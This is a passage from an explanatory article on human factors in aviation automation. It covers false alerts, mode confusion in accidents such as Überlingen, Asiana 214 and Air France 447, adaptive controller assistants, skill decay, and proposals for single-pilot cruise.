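| No conflict | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,098 alerts, 99 are true, which is about 9%. In general, if *p* is the share of encounters that are true conflicts, *h* the share of those the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless encounters on which it alerts, the probability that an alert is true is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

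When this detector gives no alert, it is wrong in only one of 98,902 encounters, but ten out of eleven of its alerts are false. A controller may therefore be right to call it unreliable, even if an engineer is also right to call it 99% accurate.

Catching every true conflict would raise the share of true alerts only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about half. Safer traffic would lower the share. If only 1 encounter in 10,000 were a true conflict, about 1% of the original detector's alerts would be true. The arithmetic is the same whether engineers wrote the detector's rules or it learned them from data.

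Alerts can be worth responding to even when most are false. With ten false alerts for each true one, turning an aircraft on the alert alone is worthwhile if failing to turn in a true conflict is more than about ten times as bad as turning needlessly. For an imminent collision, it clearly is. A controller with a minute to spare can do better by checking the radar first, especially since a needless turn may put the aircraft in another's path. But after ten false alerts, the controller may stop checking the radar as well.

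### Do controllers ignore true alerts?

Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for it in real operations by examining radar tracks and alert data surrounding 495 conflict alerts in the United States. They classified 45% of the alerts as false, with the proportion ranging from 28% to 58%.

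Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, as the cry-wolf account predicts. But the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Many controllers had changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. The conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered 497 alerts from five facilities and found that more false alerts were not associated with more losses of separation.

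This is good evidence that controllers can tolerate many false alerts if they are following the traffic themselves. Because they already knew where the aircraft were going, they could recognise false alerts and already knew about many of the true conflicts. When a conflict was hard to visualise, however, they depended more on the system to find it but complied less when it alerted them. Controllers most need help with these conflicts, and Wickens and colleagues suggested modifying the system to address them.

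The false-alert rates in the study were also moderate. More than half of the alerts were true, compared with 9% in the calculation above. Controllers elsewhere have worked with much higher false-alert rates. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts issued over 11 months by a system covering upper airspace in West Africa. Experts judged 313 of them (99.4%) false. These alerts are meant to be one of the last barriers against a collision, and the paper warns that controllers may come to disregard them, particularly if other alarms use the same sound. However, only two alerts were true, which is too few to tell from the response record whether controllers had begun to disregard them.

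*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, which used data from American en-route, approach and tower facilities, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts and that many alerts were very brief. Counting unanswered alerts would not show how often controllers ignore correct ones, because a controller who does nothing may have already dealt with the problem or seen that it would resolve itself.

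### Überlingen: rejecting correct advice

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany after one crew acted against a correct automated instruction. The collision killed all 71 people on board, 69 on a Tupolev Tu-154, many of them children, and the two crew members of a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft. Both aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet under the control of a centre in Zurich.

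Each aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. When two aircraft come dangerously close, their TCAS units exchange signals and choose opposite manoeuvres, so one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend. This protects the aircraft only if neither crew does the opposite of its own instruction.

According to the German accident investigation bureau's 2004 report, the Zurich controller noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds after he began that instruction, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing descended, and the Tupolev's crew, who had already started down, continued to descend after the controller repeated his instruction. He did not know what TCAS had advised either crew. If the Tupolev's crew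 had followed the TCAS advisory to climb, the aircraft would have passed each other safely.

Nothing suggests that this crew had learned from false alarms to ignore TCAS. They had two contradictory instructions, less than a minute to choose between them and a controller urging them to hurry. The investigators found that the international regulations and the manufacturer's and operators' instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. An explanation based only on too little trust in automation would omit most of these factors.

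Maintenance work had disabled the visual warning from the ground system's conflict alert, and nobody in the control room noticed the audible warning, which came 32 seconds before the collision. The controller was also covering two workstations while a colleague rested.

International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend, even when a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Pilots will sometimes manoeuvre needlessly as a result. But a crew that stops to judge whether the instruction is right may run out of time to respond, and a crew that judges wrongly can undo the other crew's correct response.

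## How do pilots and controllers lose track of what the automation is doing?

At Überlingen, each crew heard a clear instruction from its own TCAS. In other accidents, the automation worked as designed, but the pilots expected it to do something else. This mode confusion is possible because the same autopilot can fly an aircraft in many different ways.

A mode determines which targets the automation holds and which controls it uses to hold them. In vertical-speed mode, for example, the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to keep a selected rate of climb or descent, while the autothrottle adjusts engine power to keep the speed. In level-change mode, the engines stay at climb power or idle and the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to keep the speed, with no set rate of climb or descent. A pilot who mistakes one mode for the other may take normal behaviour for a fault or overlook a real problem.

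The flight management system offers many such modes. Pilots can enter a whole route with heights and speeds through a keyboard and let the system fly it, or select single targets on a panel in front of them. Abbreviations on the main flight display show which modes are active and which are armed, meaning ready to take over when some condition is met. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five ways of changing altitude with one such system. They also described three ways in which a mode can change:

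- The pilot selects another mode, or does something else that changes the mode as a side effect.
- The aircraft reaches a target. When it arrives at the selected altitude, for instance, the system stops climbing and holds that altitude.
- A protection takes effect. If the pilot selects too steep a climb in vertical-speed mode, the aircraft slows down, and the system switches to level change to keep the speed safe.

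Only the first kind of change requires the pilot to act at the time. The second kind may follow from a target that the pilot entered half an hour earlier.

### What pilots did not know about their modes

In surveys from the late 1980s, about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. About 20% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods put the same statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, got broadly similar answers, and asked them to describe actual surprises. Only 135 of 887 pilots replied, and those with a surprise to describe may have been more likely to reply, so the descriptions are more useful than the percentages.

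Pilots made 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded, most often the protective switch from vertical speed to level change. Another 38 reports concerned the calculations behind vertical navigation, the mode that plans and flies the descent. In one case, a controller told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, but the crew did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft stayed level past the point where it should have started down, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the crew started the descent themselves, the computer made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path.

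Sarter and Woods then tested 20 airline pilots on an hour-long flight in a 737-300 training simulator, using events and questions designed to reveal what the pilots understood. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, and six were about to finish this part of their training for it.

| Event or question | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 4 said at once that they would disconnect the autothrottle |
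| Leave the automatic approach mode to avoid other traffic | 3 knew all three ways; 14 suggested at least one that would not work |
| Predict the main mode indications during take-off | 5 named both |
| Say when the go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew |

The first result matters because, below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back. One of the four pilots who gave the right answer did so only because he thought it was standard procedure. Three others did not apply the step when they needed it but remembered it when the researchers asked directly, so they might have passed a written test.

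Experience helped with routine steps. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once without activating a mode to fly to it, while only two of the 14 experienced pilots did so. But the two groups differed clearly on only three of the tasks in the scenario. On ordinary flights, pilots activate modes every day but almost never have to abandon a take-off at 40 knots. One pilot said after the scenario, "I never knew that I did not know this." Ordinary flights give pilots little chance to discover such misunderstandings.

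The researchers only asked pilots about several of the events, including the abandoned take-off, so these answers do not show how many pilots would have mishandled a real one. Two pilots said they would hold the throttles back by hand, which might have worked. The researchers got more direct evidence by cutting the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the right display, where the only cue was that some symbols had disappeared.

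### Twenty years later

A joint group of US regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers reviewed accidents, incidents and observations of normal flights for the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The group credited automated systems with significantly improving safety, but found that mode confusion errors "continue to occur". Investigators had cited mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents the group reviewed, a figure that does not describe airline accidents in general. Sarter and Woods were both members of the group, so its finding is not wholly independent of the earlier research.

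Some airlines responded to mode confusion by requiring pilots to call out every mode change. Observers on normal flights found that correct callouts and cross-checks did not fully protect crews from it. A pilot can correctly read "level change" aloud without foreseeing that the aircraft is about to climb. The crews who avoided confusion had worked out beforehand what a mode would do and briefed each other on it, in more depth than their procedures required. Several airlines reported that they had stressed mode awareness so much that pilots paid too little attention to the flight path.

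For new aircraft, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group recommended fewer and simpler modes, with better feedback when they change.

### Comparing two state diagrams

Engineers can describe mode confusion precisely with two state diagrams. One shows the machine's modes and the events that switch it between them. The other shows the modes and events as the operator understands them, and is usually much smaller. It can leave out internal states of the autopilot that the operator doesn't need to know, but it must be right about the differences that matter for flying the aircraft.

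The comparison follows both diagrams through the same events. If the machine is in state *s* and the operator's diagram is in state *q*, then after an event *e* the machine moves to δ(*s*, *e*) and the operator expects μ(*q*, *e*), where δ and μ are the rules of the two diagrams. Starting from a matching pair, a computer tries every possible event, records each new pair it reaches and continues from there. It flags any pair in which the operator would expect the aircraft to do something materially different from what it will do. The search must end, because a machine with 30 states and an operator's diagram with eight can form at most 240 pairs. The computer scientist John Rushby ran this kind of automated search on a model of the MD-88 airliner's autopilot and found a known surprise in which the autopilot cancels its own levelling-off at the selected altitude.

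An Airbus A320 accident at Bangalore in 1990 offers a simple example. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot put the aircraft into open descent without realising it. In that mode the engines go to idle, the autopilot keeps the speed by lowering the nose, and the system ignores any altitude limits programmed earlier. Pilots could select the mode deliberately, but it also became active if they chose a lower altitude within 200 feet of the one selected before, while the aircraft was levelling off. Suppose that a pilot descending in vertical-speed mode believes that turning the altitude selector changes only the target:

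| Where the pilot selects a lower altitude | Machine's next mode | Mode the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200 feet from the old target | Vertical speed | Vertical speed |
| Within 200 feet of the old target | Open descent | Vertical speed |

The pilot's rule may work on hundreds of flights before it fails. Ten seconds before impact at Bangalore, the crew discovered what had happened, but the engines were at idle and it was too late to recover.

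Once the comparison has found such a point, the airline can teach pilots the exception, or the manufacturer can remove the change or make it easier to notice. Teaching the exception is quickest, but it gives pilots another rule to remember and use under pressure, and many pilots in the simulator study failed to do that.

The method also depends on having the right diagram for the operator. Researchers can derive one from training manuals or interviews, but pilots differ, and some hold beliefs that are not in any manual. The method does not account for a pilot who knows the rules but misreads the display.

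### Air Inter 148: one number, two meanings

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. It had begun its descent at the right place but descended at about 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times the correct rate.

On the A320, pilots could set a descent as either an angle or a vertical speed. Both values appeared in the same small window, and a button switched between them. "-3.3" meant a path sloping down at 3.3 degrees, and "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. Sarter and Woods noted that the numbers looked almost the same, so pilots had to check the mode indication to tell them apart.

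The difference for the aircraft is large. Vertical speed is ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the descent angle. At an illustrative 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 15,200 feet per minute over the ground, so a 3.3-degree path takes it down at

15,200 × tan 3.3° ≈ 880 feet per minute.

At 3,300 feet per minute, the aircraft descends nearly four times as fast, on a slope of about 12 degrees. From 3,000 feet above level ground, the crew would have 55 seconds before impact instead of almost three and a half minutes.

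The French commission of inquiry established the rate of descent but could not determine with certainty why the aircraft descended at that rate. The commission thought it fairly probable that the crew had confused the two modes or selected the wrong value, and very unlikely that the control panel had failed. Accounts that present the misread "33" as fact therefore overstate the commission's findings. The crew were also busy lining up with the runway and preparing to land, and the aircraft had no system to warn them of the ground ahead.

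Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed with all four digits. This made the two targets look different without requiring pilots to learn anything new, and the change was worth making even if the crew of Flight 148 had made some other mistake.

### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that stopped controlling speed

The evidence on what the automation did is much firmer for Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 that struck a seawall at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, killing three passengers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the approach in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*.

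The aircraft lined up with the runway about 14 nautical miles away, in good weather and slightly above the normal descent path. A controller asked the crew to keep 180 knots until five miles from the runway. The crew managed the descent badly and reached the five-mile point well above the path.

To get down faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, which flies the aircraft towards the altitude selected on the panel. That altitude was 3,000 feet and the aircraft was already below it, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot had not announced the new mode, according to slides in the NTSB's *Operational Factors*. AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that the second pilot most likely missed the change because he was waiting for the aircraft to slow down enough to extend the flaps further.

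The pilot flying stopped the climb by disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers back to idle. Moving the levers by hand in this mode switched the autothrottle to HOLD, which leaves the levers where the pilot puts them and does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The pilot flying then lowered the nose to descend, with the engines still at idle.

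The crew missed another chance to restore speed control when the pilot flying called for the flight directors, which show steering guidance, to be switched off. According to AIN, switching both off together would have reset the autothrottle, but they were never off at the same time.

At 500 feet, the engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700. Either should have led the crew to abandon the landing. But the speed had fallen to 137 knots, which was right for landing, and the aircraft was still slightly above the path, so a glance at those two readings could have reassured them. The speed kept falling. The crew recognised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but they didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

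In this accident, the pilot's mental model of the autothrottle lacked a state called HOLD, in which the autothrottle was on but did not control speed. He believed it controlled speed whenever it was on. *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01* attributed the loss of speed control to his "faulty mental model" of this logic. According to the NTSB investigator Roger Cox, Boeing had introduced HOLD so that pilots could adjust the thrust briefly without disconnecting the autothrottle, as they had to do on older models. This saved a step on ordinary flights, but it meant that pilots could not assume the autothrottle was controlling speed just because it was on.

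Mode confusion explains only part of the accident. A crew that knew nothing about HOLD could still have seen the speed falling and added power. According to the NTSB, the causes included the poor descent, the unintended loss of speed control, the inadequate monitoring of speed and the late decision to climb away. The contributing factors it listed included the system's complexity, its inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, fatigue and weak supervision.

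### What remains when the behaviour is learned

A neural network that suggests headings may have no list of modes. It uses the same calculation each time to turn a traffic picture into a heading, and no engineer wrote an instruction such as "now switch to level change". It may still treat two similar situations very differently, but nobody has drawn those differences as a state diagram, and new data or a model update may change them.

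The system around the network still has modes. Other software has to determine whether the network is active, whether it is degraded because an input has failed, and whether the traffic or weather has moved outside its operational design domain. Engineers write the rules for these states, so they can compare the states with the operator's understanding of them in the way described above. This comparison can show whether a controller would know that the network is active, but not what heading the controller should expect from it.

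Operators find such boundaries difficult even with conventional automation. EASA (2013) surveyed 151 people, most of them pilots or trainers, and found wide agreement that uncommanded mode changes and transitions to degraded modes cause problems. Respondents also said it is difficult to understand what is happening when automation reaches the limit of its operating domain and disconnects. Controllers also deal with degraded equipment, as on the night of the Überlingen collision, when the ground system's conflict alert was working without its visual warning.

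Suppose a learned conflict detector stops giving advice because a storm has pushed traffic onto routes absent from its training data. If its panel goes blank, just as it does when there are no conflicts, the controller cannot tell from the panel that they should search the radar at once. The simulator pilots took minutes to notice that their guidance symbols had disappeared, which suggests that a blank panel would be a poor warning.

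### Assistants that take over tasks

Some assistants for controllers are adaptive, which means they reassign tasks between the controller and the software as conditions change. This can relieve a busy controller, but it also adds a new kind of mode. The controller must know what each function does and who is currently responsible for it.

Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, designed such an assistant, called CODA, for en-route controllers. It has three modes:

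| Mode | What the assistant does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | Allocates every task |
| Proactive-Light | Proposes to take a task | Must approve first |
| Proactive-Strong | Takes a task after giving notice | Can veto or reclaim it |

CODA chooses the mode from estimates of traffic complexity, routine workload and the controller's mental state, which it infers from bodily signals and behaviour. It rates each as low, medium or high (1, 2 or 3), both now and for the near future, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations of ratings. It then calculates a weighted average of the present and predicted ratings for each of the three, and uses the highest score to choose the mode. The mode changes when that score stays beyond a threshold for long enough. The threshold for moving up is higher than the one for moving down, which keeps the system from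 switching rapidly back and forth.

This makes sense as engineering, but a controller could find it hard to follow. Suppose the system gives the present and the prediction equal weight, enters Proactive-Light at a score of 2 and leaves it at 1. Quiet traffic with a busy period ahead scores (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the mode changes while the radar screen still looks calm. If the prediction then drops to medium, the score falls to 1.5 and the system stays in Proactive-Light. With the same traffic, it would have stayed in Manual if the prediction had never risen above medium. The controller therefore cannot work out the mode from the traffic and has to read it from the display.

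The system also leaves Proactive-Strong if the mental-state estimate becomes unreliable, however heavy the traffic is. A faulty sensor could therefore return decisions to a controller just when help is most useful.

Veyrié and colleagues developed the design in three workshops with participants including eight experienced en-route instructors. The participants wanted help with routine work, such as changing the code by which radar identifies an aircraft, but wanted the controller to stay responsible for separation. Whether the assistant may help therefore depends on the purpose of a task as well as its type. It may help with a speed change that smooths the flow of traffic, but not with one that keeps two aircraft apart, and it may not take over any flight in a suspected conflict. Even a routine task can be part of a plan that the software has no record of, as when a controller deliberately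 delays an instruction to keep other options open. The assistant may then act on an incorrect model of the controller's intentions, even if the controller understands the assistant's mode perfectly.

Participants in the last workshop complained that "you cannot see what CODA is doing". They wanted the radar screen to mark its actions and show about five or six minutes of past and coming mode changes, because controllers plan roughly that far ahead. One participant commented that three minutes "becomes uncomfortable". This fits the working group's finding that anticipating modes protected pilots better than announcing them.

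They also rejected the prototype's five-second veto window in Proactive-Strong. They said ten seconds would be better and 15 better still, and that a controller should be able to take a task back until the assistant has started on it. These figures come from only two controllers, and the workshops did not measure whether a longer window prevents errors. The concern is sound, though, because Proactive-Strong treats the absence of a veto as consent and comes into use when the controller is likely to be busiest and therefore most likely to miss the notice. A longer window reduces that risk but also delays the relief the mode is meant to provide.

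## Can a person take over after long reliance on automation?

Handing a task back to a pilot or controller works only if that person can do it at that moment. They may not know what is happening, they may be too startled to think clearly, or they may have lost the skill. These problems need different remedies. A better display may help a pilot who has lost track of the aircraft's position, but it won't restore a forgotten procedure. Even a pilot in good practice can react badly when an alarm sounds after hours of quiet.

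In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored knowledge, and varied how much control participants kept. When the system failed, low situation awareness went with slower decisions. How much awareness participants lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that participants had shifted from active to passive processing, since people take in less when they watch a program decide than when they decide for themselves. If so, a supervisor could keep looking at the right display and still lose track of the situation.

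Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden, such as a loud alarm. Surprise is the discovery that events don't match expectations, and it can last until the person works out why. In a 2013 experiment, Casner, Geven and Williams gave airline pilots stalls, wind shear and engine failures, all of which pilots practise routinely. The pilots responded well when the events came as they did in training, but when they came unexpectedly, the responses were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot. The pilots had the skills, so a good result in a scheduled check may be a poor guide to how a pilot will handle a real emergency.

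### Which flying skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a full simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in aircraft with a flight management computer. Eleven said they sometimes flew with the autopilot off to keep in practice, but only two ever switched off the flight director as well, and none practised navigating by radio beacons alone.

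The pilots flew part of the session by hand, without the flight director, following a route stored in the computer. In another part, they had to navigate without the computer.

| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| **Flying by hand without the flight director** | |
| Keep to the course on arrival | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Keep to the assigned height on arrival | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Keep to the assigned speed after abandoning the landing | 12 of 32 assignments |
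| **Navigating without the computer** | |
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |

The pilots' manual flying was mostly sound, except for speed control in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing. Their navigation was worse, and only one pilot avoided a significant error. They could still operate the equipment but made mistakes when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots read out an altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without the automation has to "build that picture, rely on it, and update it".

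The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that announces such failures. With one exception, every pilot remarked on every problem, but many did not investigate it. When one altimeter lagged, 31% did not check the others, and 75% strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed down enough to set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft is about to stall. Half of the pilots set it off between 4 and 13 times.

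Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session tended to do worse. Off-task thoughts correlated with navigation errors (0.56) and with the number of stick shaker warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they let it run unattended. That is plausible, but the study had 16 pilots and did not experimentally control mind wandering, so the less attentive pilots may have been weaker to begin with.

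The experiment also did not measure the same pilots earlier or include a comparison group who flew without automation, so it shows which skills are weak but not how far they have declined. Mengelkoch and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1971, which strengthens the case for decay. After four months without flying, their pilots retained well-learned control skills but had forgotten much of the procedures. Airline pilots who reported practising puzzling instrument failures did no better in the 2014 tests, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar failures.

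### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

If people lose awareness by giving up decisions, then the more a system does, the worse they should cope when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, basing it on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation (DOA). A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more within a stage of the work, such as analysing information, or took on later stages, such as choosing an action.

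The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means it worsened with every step.

| Measure | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 |
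| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload as rated by participants | −0.24 |

The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments comparing automation that only informed people with automation that chose an action for them. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The proposed explanation, which is close to Endsley and Kiris's, is that choosing an action keeps a person engaged with the situation, which helps when the automation stops.

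The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks. Individual results suggest that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both. Most of the 18 experiments used students. The one with professional controllers showed no relationship on any measure, and in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, situation awareness tended to improve with more automation. The analysis also recorded only whether differences were statistically significant, so it cannot be used to estimate how many seconds or errors an extra step of automation adds.

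Even a strong lumberjack effect would not always favour less automation. Suppose that a higher degree brings a benefit *b* each time it works and an extra cost *k* each time it fails, and that it fails with probability *p*. It is worth having when

(1 − *p*)*b* > *pk*, or *p* < *b*/(*b* + *k*).

If a failure does 10,000 times as much harm as a routine success does good, the extra automation is worth using only if it fails less than about once in 10,000 uses.

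In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the effect with licensed crews who carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator, with varying amounts of computer support. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction, and neither workload nor performance during failures changed as predicted. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

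Wickens and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test the effect. Their most serious objection was that the computerised procedures never failed. The failure was in a plant valve, and it would be unsurprising if better support helped crews deal with that. The study also had no measure of routine performance, and perhaps too few crews (eight in each condition) to detect a difference. Its awareness measure tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important, not what the readings were, so an operator could know that a valve mattered without knowing whether it was open. The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation.

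These objections weaken the nuclear study as a refutation, but evidence from skilled crews is still missing. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson use three aviation events to argue against defining automation failure too narrowly. The definition matters in practice because pilots may have to take over after a sensor fails, even if the automation behaves as its designers intended. For advisories, the safest reading is that designers should expect some loss of readiness when software starts choosing the action, and should measure that loss with the people who will use the system.

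### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The captain had left for his rest period about eight minutes before the emergency began, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, gave this sequence in its 2012 final report:

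| Time (UTC) | Since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 0:00 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the autothrust. One co-pilot takes control and raises the nose. |
| 02:10:16 | 0:11 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speed readings. |
| 02:10:51 | 0:46 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The pilot flying adds power but keeps raising the nose. |
| About 02:11:10 | 1:05 | The aircraft reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet, up from 35,000. |
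| About 02:11:42 | 1:37 | The captain returns. Within seconds the warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 02:14:28 | 4:23 | The recordings end. |

Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers received inconsistent speeds, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. The ice disturbed the readings for only about a minute. According to the BEA, the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it and never recognised the stall, so they did not make the control inputs that could have ended it.

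All three obstacles to taking over contributed. The BEA held that startle played a major part in destabilising the flight path. The crew also lacked an accurate picture of the situation, and the stall warning made it harder to form one. At very low measured speeds, the system treated its readings of the wing's angle as invalid and silenced the warning. Lowering the nose was correct, but when the pilot flying did so, the readings became valid and the warning came back. As for skill, neither co-pilot had been trained at high altitude in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed, so this was a gap in training rather than a skill lost through disuse.

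The BEA did not list overreliance on automation among the causes of the accident, although a common account is that the pilots had relied on it so much that they could no longer fly. The autopilot disconnected with an alarm, and the crew responded at once. Years of automated cruising may well have left the co-pilots with little feel for the aircraft at that height, but the recordings cannot establish this, and the missing training would explain much of the same behaviour. The best argument for automation bias concerns the flight director, whose guidance disappeared and reappeared several times. The BEA thought this guidance may have led the crew to believe their inputs were right.

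The pilots in Casner's simulator also had trouble with false airspeeds, although they did not face an autopilot disconnection at night in bad weather. Fourteen of the 16 lowered the nose at the first stall warning, so the sustained nose-up inputs on Flight 447 were not what most trained pilots would do. Other crews flying the same family of aircraft had also lost their airspeed readings in cruise and had not crashed. Mohrmann (2026), in *Solving the brittleness problem*, attributes accidents of the past two decades to crews responding poorly when complex systems leave them with an opaque or ambiguous situation. That explanation fits Flight 447 better than simple overreliance, because the crew had to make sense of contradictory cues that their procedures had not prepared them for.

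### One pilot during the cruise

Flight 447 had two pilots at the controls and a third close by. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, or eMCO, in which one pilot would fly alone for long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps. Both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA for approval between 2019 and 2022.

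The case for reducing crews has some merit. Cruise is usually quiet and largely automated, and a pilot who has slept may land the aircraft better than one who has sat awake all night. Pilots already take short naps in their seats, called controlled rest, while the other pilot flies. Airbus argued that new technology would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better. EASA, in a paper to the UN's civil aviation organisation, also gave lower operating costs as a reason, and Travel Tomorrow adds that needing fewer pilots would ease sudden crew shortages.

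EASA commissioned a study of whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots throughout. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on literature, interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments. They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate equivalent safety. The main problems were:

- **Sleep inertia.** A person who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. Controlled rest lasts at most 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery, but the simulated eMCO period lasted 150 minutes including recovery.
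- **Incapacitation.** In one simulation, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Existing sensors are less accurate, especially when the signs are subtle.
- **Cross-checking.** A lone pilot has no one to catch mistakes. In one experiment, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport at first, and the error came to light only after the resting pilot returned.
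- **Physical needs.** The lone pilot may urgently need the toilet before the other is fully awake.

The emergency on Flight 447 lasted less than four and a half minutes, an eighth of the time that sleep inertia can last. In an emergency that short, the lone pilot would have to manage almost unaided or accept help from someone barely awake. Most participants in one of the simulator experiments found it hard to keep the woken pilot from working during a fixed recovery period, particularly if that pilot was the captain.

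Some results were more favourable to eMCO. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting, and the researchers found no effect of sleep inertia on their performance. But the experiment had few participants, and crews said it was difficult to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. Rutten and colleagues also could not assess some of the proposed support systems, because the manufacturers had not provided details. The study therefore shows that the safety case is missing, but it does not rule out a future cockpit that could support one. It also weakens the economic argument, since the researchers expected no financial benefit unless regulators let crews work longer, and they found no sign of such a change.

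EASA accepted the conclusion and redirected its rulemaking towards "smart cockpit" technology for flights that keep two pilots. These systems would reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness. EASA would consider smaller crews only after the systems had proved beneficial in ordinary service. The agency had planned to decide on reduced-crew operations in 2027 but delayed the decision to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). By September 2026 it was moving towards AI requirements for particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), a report from demonstrations in Cologne.

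Unions oppose any reduction in crew. In its campaign *Safety Starts With 2*, the international transport workers' federation (ITF) calls the idea "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and demands at least two pilots at every stage of flight. The unions have jobs at stake, but their safety argument is consistent with the study's finding on cross-checks. American regulators have become stricter about some much smaller aircraft. In September 2026, the FAA withdrew an authorisation that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The agency cited safety concerns and widespread noncompliance with the old rules, so the decision is weak evidence about eMCO.

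### Taking back a sector

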